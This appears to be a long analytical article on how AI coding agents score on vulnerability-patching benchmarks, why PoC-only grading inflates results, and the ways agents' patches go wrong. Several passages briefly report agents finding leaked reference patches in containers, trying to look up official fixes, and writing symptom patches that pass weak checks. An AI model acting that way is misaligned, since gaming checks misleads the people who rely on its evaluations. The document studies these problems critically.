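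EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). The proofs apply to the programs running in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They don't cover parts of a library that those programs never use, or the different machine code that a compiler produces for other processors.

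For memory errors, this is much stronger than fuzzing. With the symptom patch, `print_label` could still overflow, so the proof would fail if the test program for the photo-album software opened albums, drew their pages and printed their labels. If the test program never printed a label, the symptom patch would pass.

A program can be proven not to crash and still fail to do its job. Such a proof could hold for PHP's defensive patch, because the patch raises an error in an orderly way, and for a patch that rejects every input. Such proofs usually don't cover logic bugs either.

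Proofs can cover correct behaviour if somebody has defined it precisely. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Most programs have no such standard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

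### Checking a patch for a new flaw

A maintainer who faces a newly reported flaw has no reference patch to compare with, and no maintainers' test unless somebody writes one. The maintainer can still build the program, run the PoC with and without the patch, run the old tests and fuzz the patched version. The maintainer can also try to prove that the program doesn't crash, though none of the patching benchmarks so far requires such a proof.

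Fuzzing results are harder to interpret without a reference. PatchBench attributes a crash to the target flaw if it occurs in V but not in R. When a maintainer has no R and a fuzzer crashes the patched program, somebody has to trace the cause to find out whether the patch is incomplete or the fuzzer found a different bug.

Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program's output with that of the vulnerable version. This can reveal accidental damage, but it also flags changes that a correct fix makes on purpose. Given the album with a long title and no pages, the vulnerable program opens the file and the correctly patched program rejects it. The program with the symptom patch also opens it, so the comparison would flag the correct patch and miss the bad one. A difference is therefore a reason to examine a patch more closely, but not to reject it automatically.

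The program's documentation can partly replace the missing reference. PHP's manual allows calls to `range()` that mix numbers and text, so a maintainer or an agent could have written a test for `range(9.9, '0')` before anyone had a fix, and the defensive patch would have failed it.

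## What current agents score

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol repairs 97% of vulnerabilities on SEC-bench, 84% on PatchEval-Verified and 59% on PatchBench. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes PatchEval-Verified, a revision of PatchEval. The smallest benchmark with published scores is CVE-Bench, a set of 20 Python vulnerabilities maintained by Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro, an independent researcher. Its results appear in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026). Two older benchmarks are also called CVE-Bench.

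| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent and model | Results published | PoC pass rate | Solved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | 300 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Sep 2026 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| PatchBench | 213 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Sep 2026 | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| PatchBench | 213 | OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | Sep 2026 | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| PatchBench | 213 | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | Sep 2026 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
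| PatchBench | 213 | Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | Sep 2026 | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| PatchBench | 213 | OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | Sep 2026 | 93.0% | 47.9% |
| PatchBench | 213 | OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Sep 2026 | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| PatchBench | 213 | Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | Sep 2026 | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| PatchBench | 213 | OpenHands, GPT-5 | Sep 2026 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| PatchBench | 213 | OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2026 | 85.9% | 38.0% |
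| PatchBench | 213 | OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sep 2026 | 57.7% | 31.5% |
| PatchBench | 213 | RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | Sep 2026 | 46.5% | 29.6% |
| Test set of Le and colleagues | 112 | OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 2026 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Test set of Le and colleagues | 112 | OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Test set of Le and colleagues | 112 | OpenCode, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
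| AI Cyber Challenge final | 63 | Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025 agent) | 2026 | – | 52% |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | 63 | Best of ten agents from February 2026 | Mar 2026 | – | about 71% |
| PatchEval | 230 | SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nov 2025 | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| PatchEval-Verified | 230 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Since Jul 2026 | – | 83.9% |
| *Vul4Py* | 100 | OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2026 | 51% | 43% |
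| CVE-Bench, full advisory | 20 | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 60% |

The PoC pass rate is the share of tasks in which the original PoC no longer triggers the flaw. A dash means the evaluators gave no separate figure.

Benchmarks differ in what counts as solving a task. SEC-bench requires only that the program compiles and the PoC stops working. PatchBench also tests related inputs, compares outputs and runs the project's unit tests. Le and colleagues require patches to pass the maintainers' test, and Team Atlanta's reviewers read every patch that passed the automatic checks. PatchEval, *Vul4Py* and CVE-Bench run a security test for each flaw as well as tests of the project's other functions, and PatchEval-Verified uses revised security tests. An agent that scores higher on one benchmark therefore isn't necessarily better than an agent that scores lower on another.

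### How much the PoC check inflates scores

On average, the 11 agents on PatchBench stopped the PoC in 83.1% of tasks but passed the full checks in 45.3%. Replaying only the PoC would therefore count 1.83 times as many successes. This ratio ranges from 1.57 for RoboDuck to 2.27 for OpenHands with GPT-5, so dividing a PoC-only score by 1.83 won't reliably correct it.

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the proof of concept (PoC) in 207 of the 213 tasks. In 174 tasks its patch also withstood the related crashing inputs, and in 126 of those it preserved the program's normal behaviour. Shen and colleagues found that the average pass rate across all agents was 95.7% on the check for new memory errors on harmless inputs, 79.9% on the unit tests and 75.5% on the comparison of outputs.

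PoC-only grading also changes the order of the agents. OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol would come first and Codex third. OpenHands with GPT-5 moves the furthest, from fourth place by PoC pass rate to eighth by solved rate. It stopped the PoC in 39 more tasks than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash (205 against 166) but solved four fewer under the full set of checks (90 against 94). The four-task difference could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that the Gemini model patches better.

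PatchBench's flaws are unusually hard to locate, so its scores probably understate how well agents patch everyday vulnerabilities. Yet Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the proof-of-concept crash about as often on PatchBench (97.2%) as on SEC-bench (97.3%). Evidently, the difficulty of locating the flaws didn't keep this agent from stopping the crash, which it can often do without finding the cause.

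The gap between 97.3% and 59.2% therefore reflects both stricter checks and different flaws. Separating the two effects would require running PatchBench's checks on patches for SEC-bench. Codex would probably score between the two figures in that test, because a patch near the crash is more often correct in SEC-bench.

### Progress between model generations

Le and colleagues ran three Claude models in the same agent framework on the same 112 flaws, giving each model the build scripts but not the PoC. The share of apparent successes that fail the stricter test is the number of patches that stop the PoC but fail the maintainers' test, divided by the number that stop the PoC.

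| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the maintainers' test | Apparent successes that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | 49 | 38 / 87 = 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 54 | 41 / 95 = 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 68 | 33 / 101 = 32.7% |

From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points and the PoC pass rate by 12.5. Le and colleagues conclude that newer models improve only marginally on the maintainers' tests, but that describes only the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.7 passed the maintainers' test for 14 more flaws than Sonnet 4.5 and stopped the PoC for only six more.

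The data support their conclusion better as a description of the failures that remain. Between the first model and the last, the number of flaws whose PoC still worked fell by more than half, from 25 to 11, while the number that failed the maintainers' test fell by less than a third, from 63 to 44. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line of models, so some of the improvement may come from the model's size.

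In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced correct patches for 33 of the 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge final. Team Atlanta repeated the test with ten agents from February 2026. The best correctly patched about 45 flaws, and the weakest about 36.

Most of this progress seems to be in the quality of the patches. Of the patches that passed the automatic checks, about 62% were correct for the 2025 agent and about 80% for the best agents of 2026. This implies that roughly 53 patches passed in 2025 (33 / 0.62) and 56 in 2026 (45 / 0.80). The number of correct patches rose by about a third while the number of passing patches barely changed, so an evaluation without human reviewers would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

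The 45 is probably somewhat higher than that agent would usually score, because it is the best result among ten agents that each ran once, and likely involved some luck. Memorised fixes are less of a concern here than with old public flaws, because the organisers were still preparing to release details of the contest flaws when Team Atlanta published its results.

Scores have risen much more on PatchEval. In November 2025, Wei and colleagues reported that the best agent solved 53 of 230 tasks (23.0%), even though it was given the vulnerable functions. On PatchEval-Verified, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solves 193 of 230 (83.9%). The lowest of the nine listed results is 62.6%, for Qwen 3.7 Plus in OpenCode.

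Better models surely explain part of the increase, but the tests also changed. Some of the original tests came from the projects' regression tests and accepted only a particular way of writing the fix. The revised tests check whether the vulnerability is gone, so they accept valid fixes that the old ones would have rejected. The results include no model from the 2025 study, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the new tests.

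The agents may also have had access to the answers. Each of PatchEval-Verified's containers includes a file with a patch based on the original fix. The prompt leaves out such information, but the project's main documentation doesn't mention removing the file before the agent starts. An agent with a shell might find it, as one did in an early test setup by Le and colleagues. Copying the patch wouldn't always work, because the stricter tests may reject some of the original fixes. Still, the evaluators should rule out copying before anyone relies on the 83.9%.

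### Two Python benchmarks

The agents in *Vul4Py* had a large advantage because each prompt listed the files and line numbers that the developers had changed. An agent starting from an ordinary bug report would have to find these itself. However, this version of Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

CVE-Bench tested each of five models on all 20 flaws, using three prompts that differed in how much information they gave about where to look. One gave the full security advisory. Another described what an attacker could do but named no file or function. The third gave the exact location but only a hint about the problem.

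| Model | Full advisory | Attack described, no location | Location and a hint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 30 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 29 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 26 of 60 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 |
| Laguna M.1 | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 19 of 60 |

These figures include a correction. Many of the original fixes came without tests, so Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write security tests from the advisory, the original code and the fix. Each test had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code. On 28 May 2026, Gatti Pinheiro announced that five of these tests had rejected valid fixes and recalculated the results. Every model's score rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, but the ranking stayed the same.

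GPT-5.5 solved half of its CVE-Bench runs but 81.3% of PatchEval-Verified. Test conditions probably explain much of the difference. CVE-Bench stopped each run after 20 turns and gave the agent no shell, partly to keep it from looking up fixes. GPT-5.5 averaged 19.3 tool calls per run, and at least 16 of its 30 failed runs ended without a single edit. The CVE-Bench score therefore depends partly on how quickly a model decides on a repair.

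The flaws are also newer, so the agents are less likely to have memorized the fixes. Sixteen of the 20 became public after March 2026, although some fixes may have been online earlier.

### How much could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of the flaws that an agent might face, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The usual 95% margin of error depends on the solved rate *p* and the number of tasks *n*:

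```
margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

CVE-Bench, GPT-5.5 with the full advisory: 12 of 20 solved
    1.96 × √(0.600 × 0.400 / 20)  = 0.215    range: 39% to 81%

PatchBench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol: 126 of 213 solved
    1.96 × √(0.592 × 0.408 / 213) = 0.066    range: 53% to 66%
```

With 20 tasks, the result is compatible with a true repair rate anywhere from 40% to 80%. With 213, the range is less than a third as wide, though it is probably a little too narrow because PatchBench's flaws come from only 32 projects and flaws in the same project may be similar. Neither range accounts for faulty tests or memorised fixes, and adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't solve those problems.

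Comparing two agents on the same tasks is more precise, because the tasks that both solved or both failed cancel out, leaving only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. If the agents were equally good, which of them solved each remaining task would be like a coin toss. Five tosses all land the same way one time in sixteen, which is more often than the one in twenty usually allowed for statistical significance. So if each agent ran once, a gap of five tasks or fewer can't be significant at that threshold, however large the benchmark.

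The top three agents on PatchBench solved 126, 124 and 121 tasks, scores so close that their order isn't established. Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches passed the maintainers' tests for five more flaws than Sonnet 4.0's, but that difference could also be chance.

These three agents' lead over the rest is more secure. Fourth-placed Atlantis solved 103 tasks, 18 fewer than Claude Code with Opus 4.8. All 11 agents together solved 146, so Atlantis solved at most 25 that Claude Code missed, in which case Claude Code solved 43 that Atlantis missed. Even with that split, the least favourable to Claude Code, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 25 if the two agents were equally good. Repeated runs would settle closer contests, and they needn't be expensive, since the whole PatchBench evaluation cost about $6,500, or less than $3 per attempt.

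CVE-Bench reports a statistically significant difference between OpenAI's models and Poolside's Laguna models, but the difference is significant in only four of the six pairings of an OpenAI model with a Laguna model. All four involve GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4 nano, and none involve GPT-5.4 mini.

The published probabilities also match one-sided tests, which count only chance results that favour the higher-scoring model. GPT-5.5 solved 16 tasks that Laguna XS.2 missed, and missed 6 that Laguna XS.2 solved. The reported probability is 0.028, but a two-sided test, the normal choice when nobody predicted the winner, gives about 0.055. With two-sided tests, two of the four comparisons miss the significance threshold. The calculation also treats three prompts about the same flaw as three independent tasks.

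The three OpenAI models can't be ranked at all on this evidence, although GPT-5.5 costs about 12 times as much per run as GPT-5.4 mini. Gatti Pinheiro estimates that detecting a meaningful difference between models in the same family would take about 700 tasks. None of these patching benchmarks has nearly that many tasks with runnable tests.

### Newer models

Few scores are available for the models of autumn 2026. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), updated on 5 November, covers several of these models. In its 56 patching tasks, the agent receives the source code, the PoC and the crash report. The patch must stop the PoC, and the patched program must behave like the maintainers' fixed version on hidden inputs. PatchBench uses a very similar test.

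The headline score, however, combines these tasks with 60 others in which the agent must find a flaw and write a proof of concept for it. GPT-6 Sol scores 78.0% overall, Gemini 4 Argon 77.9% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 76.3%. These figures can't be compared with solve rates on patching benchmarks.

Refusals make the combined score even harder to interpret, because Vals AI counts them as failures and some models decline to work on vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scores 41.07%. If both kinds of task count equally, as the published percentages suggest, a model could get exactly this score with 46 of the 56 patches and no PoCs, or with 32 patches and 15 PoCs. A model that ranks low on the leaderboard may therefore still have a good patching result.

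System cards, in which companies describe their tests of a new model, often report skills other than patching. Many include CyberGym (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,507 flaws. Its main task is to write a proof of concept for a flaw from a written description, so a high score isn't evidence that a model patches well. Anthropic highlights ExploitBench and ExploitGym among its cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can develop attacks from known vulnerabilities.

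Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have no score on any of these patching benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol has the best result on PatchBench. Vals AI has run its successor, GPT-6 Sol, on CyberBench's patching tasks, but Shen and colleagues didn't test it on PatchBench.

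## The ways agents' patches go wrong

On PatchBench, 81 of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the PoC but failed the further checks. Such a patch looks finished because it compiles and the crash is gone, so somebody has to read the code to find what is wrong with it.

Team Atlanta's hand review found 145 semantically incorrect patches, all for just 34 of the 63 flaws. For each of those 34, an average of more than four agents out of ten wrote an incorrect patch that the tests missed. Shen and colleagues sorted the failures on PatchBench into four patterns. The table below shows roughly how the two classifications correspond.

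| What is wrong | Team Atlanta's count | Closest PatchBench pattern | What a reviewer can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch alters or breaks normal behaviour | 55 | Deleted code; a check that rejects harmless input; a misplaced repair that changes the output | Early returns, deleted features, legal input that no longer works |
| It treats the symptom and leaves the root cause | 38 | Incomplete local check; failure to locate the faulty code | An edit at the crash site, with the bad value still arriving there |
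| Its guard is missing a condition or is too weak | 28 | Incomplete local check | A limit that is too generous, or related functions without the same check |
| It uses the wrong function or type | 15 | None | Data from an attacker treated as reliable |
| It uses the wrong mitigation strategy | 15 | None | A dangerous feature restricted when it should be off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | None | A reasonable but imperfect repair |

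Team Atlanta's counts add up to more than 145 because a few patches have several faults. Altered behaviour is the most common fault in its review, while the incomplete local check is the most common on PatchBench. Differences between the two samples could explain this. PatchBench contains only flaws whose fix lies outside the crash trace, so agents have more chances to repair the wrong place. Team Atlanta's 145 patches had all passed their projects' tests, so any that damaged tested behaviour had already been filtered out.

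### Checks that cover one crash

For each of the three agents, an incomplete local check accounts for slightly over half of the patches that stopped the PoC but still failed: 41 of 81 for Codex, 47 of 87 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and 39 of 72 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

One of Codex's 41 patches was for RDKit, a chemistry library. A malformed value made the program write past the end of a list, and Codex enlarged that list just before the write. Other crashing inputs could carry the same malformed value to lists that Codex had not enlarged.

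Team Atlanta saw agents do much the same with buffers. Some enlarged a buffer when the mistake was an off-by-one error in a calculation. Others doubled an allocation, and the program then read garbage from the extra space. In *SoK*, a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report that when programs hung, agents commonly put a fixed limit on the number of iterations without fixing the error that made the loop endless.

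A reviewer can spot these patches by tracing the bad value back from the crash. If the value still reaches the patched line, every other piece of code that uses it needs its own check.

Sometimes the agent understands the flaw but doesn't repair every place where it occurs. *ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in GPAC, a multimedia toolkit. The paper's agent added a check to one function that updates a table of media samples, but several related functions update the same table and needed the same check. The reviewer has to search for those functions, because nothing in the patch points to them.

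Long fuzzing doesn't catch every symptom patch. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, reviewers examined 305 patches by Codex and a specialised agent called Kumushi, without knowing which agent had written which patch. Every patch had stopped the PoC, passed the project's tests and survived twelve hours of fuzzing, but the reviewers judged 57 of them to be symptom patches. Twenty of these put a guard at the crash site, nine put one further downstream, eight masked a bad value, and another eight made the program tolerate a corrupted state. The reviewers used the developers' fixes only for reference, since human fixes often treat symptoms too.

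### A compiler error that crashes somewhere else

In the mruby flaw CVE-2022-1276, the crash occurs far from its cause. mruby compiles a Ruby program into bytecode, a sequence of simple instructions, which its virtual machine then executes. The compiler and the virtual machine must use the same convention for passing arguments in a call. Each argument gets its own slot if there are 14 or fewer. If there are 15 or more, the compiler should pack them into an array and put that array in one slot.

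The failure occurs when a program assigns a new value to part of a string:

1. The call has 13 ordinary arguments. Arguments passed by name take one more slot, and the value being assigned takes another, which makes 15.
2. The compiler should therefore pack the arguments once there are 13 ordinary ones. The faulty check compares the number with 14, so the arguments stay loose.
3. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments and expects to find an array in the first slot.
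4. It treats the first argument as the address of an array and reads memory outside the proper bounds.

The developers corrected the check in step 2, while the agent guarded step 4 by testing whether the first slot holds an array. The agent protected only one of the virtual machine's several routines that read arguments, so a similar operation on arrays still causes the bad read.

If the first argument is itself an array, it passes the agent's check, and the virtual machine then unpacks it as if it were the full list of arguments. A reviewer who asks how something other than an array could have reached the virtual machine won't find the answer in the patch.

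### Why agents patch at the crash site

In the mruby case, the compiler had finished running before the crash, so none of its functions could appear on the crash trace. The trace gave exact file names and line numbers in the virtual machine, and an agent that starts there finds a real invalid memory read that it can stop with a few lines of code.

Starting from the crash trace is usually sensible, because the developers' fix is on it in most SEC-bench tasks, but agents often stay there when the cause is elsewhere. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the trace. The share was 64% in the 92 tasks where the developers' fix was off the trace. These figures imply about 88% for the other 208 tasks, so the location of the developers' fix had only a moderate effect on where Codex made its edits. Some of the patches in the 64% may be sound,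 since a flaw can have more than one good repair and a patch can change several functions.

A sanitizer report can also omit a file that needs repair. Mongoose, a networking library, has a combined version of its source files, but sanitizer reports name only the separate files. Zhang and colleagues found that agents patched the files in the report and missed the combined version.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that a wrong hint can be worse than none. They gave three models the vulnerable function for each of 230 flaws and varied the hint about which lines to change. The models repaired an average of 46.3 flaws without a hint, 54.3 with the correct lines, and 42.7 when the hint pointed more than five lines away from them. The loss from a wrong hint was small, and these were models from 2025, but a crash trace can point an agent to code much further from the correct lines.

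An agent can find the right line and still fail to fix the bug. In libxml2, a library that reads XML files, a pointer could move back past the start of its buffer. Codex and Kumushi both edited the code around the subtraction that moved it. Kumushi limited the subtraction so that the pointer couldn't go too far. Codex made the function stop if the parser had been marked as finished, which left the subtraction unguarded whenever the program reached it before that mark was set. Codex had never opened the function that put the pointer into its unusual state.

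In libsndfile, an audio library, Codex first identified the right repair, which was to reject files whose block size was not a suitable multiple. This would have removed the cause. Codex then read more of the surrounding code, dropped that condition, and instead put limits on the writes that crashed.

Agents can also find a flaw's cause despite a misleading trace. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes another mruby flaw that originates in the compiler but crashes the virtual machine. The compiler replaced an instruction with a longer one after setting a jump's destination, so the jump landed in the middle of the new instruction. Kumushi, which ranks suspect functions by their connection to the crash, patched the virtual machine instead of the compiler. Codex wrote a small program to display the bytecode, saw that the jump was off by one byte, and traced the error to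 a missing condition in the compiler. Codex used GPT-5.2, an older model than the one in the PatchBench tests.

### Repairs that change what the program does

Altered behaviour is easy to miss because the same edit often contains a correct repair. Several of Team Atlanta's agents correctly added a null check, which tests whether a pointer points to anything, but they also made the function return immediately if the check failed. The function then skipped later work that it should still have done.

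In assimp, a library for 3D models, a loop failed to advance a counter when it skipped an invalid face, so the program wrote past the end of its memory. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This stopped the overflow but changed the number of faces and the layout of the resulting 3D model. Finding this mistake requires either a comparison with a correct program's output or a reviewer who knows what the model should look like.

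Deleting the code that crashes is a cruder way to stop a crash. Buttercup did this in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic. It removed the entire block that extracts information about encrypted connections, which prevented the overflow but also disabled the extraction. Large deletions are easy to spot, though they aren't always wrong. If a program releases the same memory twice, removing the second release may be the proper fix.

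A check can also be too broad. The image library OpenJPEG reads a header with three fields, which a legal file may put on one line or spread over several. The ContraFix agent blocked a malicious file by rejecting every header that spread its fields over more than one line, so it rejected legal files too. Shen and colleagues found this pattern less often than the others, because agents' checks are more often too narrow. Of the 18 Codex patches that failed only PatchBench's comparison of outputs, 15 repaired the wrong place and 3 rejected too much.

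Some patches introduce new bugs. Zhang and colleagues describe one that made part of an encoding routine unreachable by adding an extra `break` statement, and another that leaked memory by removing the call that freed it.

### Misplaced trust

In a flaw based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, the code read a packet's length from the packet itself and used it in a memory operation, so an attacker could set the length to any number. Many of Team Atlanta's agents recognised that the length needed checking but still relied on the number in the packet. A reviewer has to know which of the project's functions return a verified length, which may not be obvious from the functions' names.

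One flaw was based on Log4j2, a Java logging library that could look up objects through a Java service called JNDI. The correct fix was to disable these lookups entirely, but many agents instead allowed them for a list of approved protocols. Such a patch may be tidy, change the right file and cause no crashes, but still leave an attacker a way in. PatchBench has no equivalent category, probably because it covers C and C++ flaws that a sanitizer can detect, where there is rarely any doubt about what the code should allow.

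### When there is no working patch

An agent that can't build the project, loses track of the relevant code or stops early has failed in a different way, and its user can see the failure. Four agents ran PatchBench with GPT-5.6 Sol as their only model. Their published rates give these numbers of tasks:

| Agent | No patch that stopped the PoC | Stopped the PoC but failed other checks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
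| Codex | 6 | 81 | 126 |
| OpenHands | 4 | 85 | 124 |
| Buttercup | 59 | 63 | 91 |
| RoboDuck | 114 | 36 | 63 |

With the same model, Codex almost always produced a patch that stopped the crash, while RoboDuck failed to do so in more than half the tasks. These failures come largely from the frameworks. For example, Buttercup had trouble retrieving code, and RoboDuck exited early. RoboDuck produced fewer deceptive patches, but this doesn't show that it was more careful, because it produced far fewer patches that could have misled anyone.

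Older models also made simple coding errors. Wei and colleagues show a patch by Gemini 2.5 Pro with mismatched quotation marks and another, written with SWE-agent, that used an undefined variable. When they ran DeepSeek-R1 in Claude Code, 218 of its 224 failures were timeouts. They suspect Claude Code is poorly suited to other companies' models but could not inspect its internal steps. A timeout may also come from a fault in the test setup, such as the hidden safety requests that Le and colleagues discovered.

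An agent that doesn't find the right place to edit, or moves away from it, can end up with a bad patch or no patch at all. The Kumushi researchers ran PatchAgent ten times on each flaw in their set and studied the 24 that it never repaired. In nine cases, it never found or examined the code the developers had fixed. In another nine, it looked at the correct line but edited something else. In the remaining six, it stayed on the correct line, but its patches either didn't compile or didn't stop the crash.

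Some flaws give the agent little information to work with. Zhang and colleagues list seven Java flaws for which neither the contest systems nor two simpler agents produced a valid patch. Four were infinite loops, which cause a timeout and leave little evidence of where the fault is.

### The model or the task

PatchBench's instructions told agents twice to address the root cause. But the only test they supplied was a command that replayed the PoC, and they said a valid fix eliminates any sanitizer errors or crashes. An agent could therefore guard the crash site, run the test and get the result it had been told to expect. This made it easy to stop too early, but it doesn't fully excuse such a patch, because the agent could have written more inputs of its own.

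How often agents' patches go wrong also depends on the model. Le and colleagues compared three Claude models and found that, among patches that appeared to succeed, Opus 4.7's failed the maintainers' test least often. The task was equally easy for all three to satisfy with a patch that fixed only the symptom, so the stronger model was better at avoiding bad patches under the same incentive.

Better evidence about a flaw's cause probably helps as well. Kumushi and Codex both used GPT-5.2, but only Kumushi received a ranked list of suspect functions. Reviewers classed 15% of its patches as symptom patches, against 22% for Codex. That difference could be chance, but the gap was clearer when reviewers directly compared patches for the 144 flaws that both agents had patched. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and judged the rest equal. The suspect list may not explain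 the whole gap, because Kumushi's instructions also included advice on writing good fixes, and it cost $4.02 per flaw on average, compared with $0.86 for Codex.

Missing tests seem to be a large part of the reason patches alter a program's behaviour. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that, among its system's patches that passed the automatic checks, 27 of 28 were correct for flaws the evaluators had intended to include, but only 4 of 14 were correct for unintended flaws. The researchers attribute this difference to the lack of functional tests for the unintended flaws, although those flaws may also have been harder to repair.

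An agent's design can change the kind of mistake it makes. Liu and colleagues had two reviewers examine every patch that passed SEC-bench's checks from ContraFix and a rival, AgenticRepair.

| Reviewers' verdict | ContraFix, GPT-5-mini | AgenticRepair, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 107 of 184 (58%) | 47 of 150 (31%) |
| Incomplete, or specific to the PoC | 44 (24%) | 22 (15%) |
| Damages valid behaviour | 33 (18%) | 81 (54%) |

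ContraFix makes small changes to the PoC to find similar inputs that don't crash, then compares the program's values in the two cases, which helps it locate where legal input ends and dangerous input begins. AgenticRepair tends to combine several repair ideas, and its patches edited 2.2 times as many separate places on average. It did far more damage to valid behaviour despite running on the larger model, so model size can't explain the difference.

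A patch can stop several crashing inputs and still be incomplete. ContraFix tests its patches on the PoC and on variants of it that also crash the unpatched program, but a quarter of the patches it accepted were incomplete. Variants of one input tend to follow the same path through the program, so they may never run a related function with the same flaw.

Of the agents' mistakes, those about trust have the least to do with agents being rewarded for stopping a crash. More tests could reject the Log4j2 patches, but the agent would still need to know that restricting the lookups was the wrong policy.

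The effects of the model and the task are also harder to separate than these comparisons suggest. Le and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train new models on agent runs that passed a benchmark. If the benchmark accepts symptom patches, those patches become training examples, so a model's tendency to add a guard at the crash site may come from earlier tasks that rewarded it.

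## A disputed study of six complex vulnerabilities

Most patching benchmarks give the agent correct information. Real bug reports are less reliable, and someone who has misread a flaw may tell an agent to fix it the wrong way. In August 2026, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* reported a large test that deliberately varied the quality of the instructions. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, all of Off-by-1 Labs, a new research unit of the password-manager company 1Password, analysed 6,080 patches and found that only 26.0% were clean fixes. The security press repeated the result widely, and by September several critics had attacked it.

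### Six flaws, three modes and nine prompts

The researchers wanted flaws so recent that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. They began work on 20 May 2026 and chose six that had become public in the previous two months. Each official fix had to substantially change several files, functions or code paths. As Hoodlet explained to Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, the flaws also had to be serious enough that defenders would hurry to fix them and might turn to a language model.

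| Software | Identifier | What the flaw allows | Public since (2026) | Severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | CVE-2026-31431 | A local user gains higher privileges | 29 April | 7.8 |
| Google Chrome | CVE-2026-8512 | Code escapes the browser's sandbox | 12 May | 8.3 |
| ActiveMQ, a messaging server | CVE-2026-34197 | A logged-in user runs code remotely | 7 April | 8.8 |
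| Exim, a mail server | CVE-2026-45185 | Anyone runs code remotely | 12 May | 9.8 |
| Spring AI, a Java library | CVE-2026-22738 | Anyone runs code remotely | 26 March | 9.8 |
| Gemini CLI, a coding agent | GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g | Malicious text leads the agent to run code | 23 April | 10.0 |

The team ran ChatGPT 5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, under the access terms that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for security work. Each agent worked in three modes. It wrote a patch in one go, revised it with a validator's help, or explored the project freely. For each flaw, the team also wrote nine prompts that differed in style, completeness and accuracy. Each model attempted every combination of mode and prompt 20 times, producing 540 patches per flaw, for a total of 6,480 across both models and all six flaws.

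The researchers did not allow the agents to look up the official fix. A model checked the transcript of each attempt for signs that the agent had tried to do so, and the researchers excluded the 400 attempts it flagged.

Models also graded the patches. The model that had written a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model graded it too, and the researchers averaged the two grades. TechRadar's *Shock horror* breaks down the failures:

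| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw and leaves other behaviour alone | 26.0% |
| Fixes the flaw but wrongly changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Doesn't fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixes the flaw but adds a new one | 2.3% |
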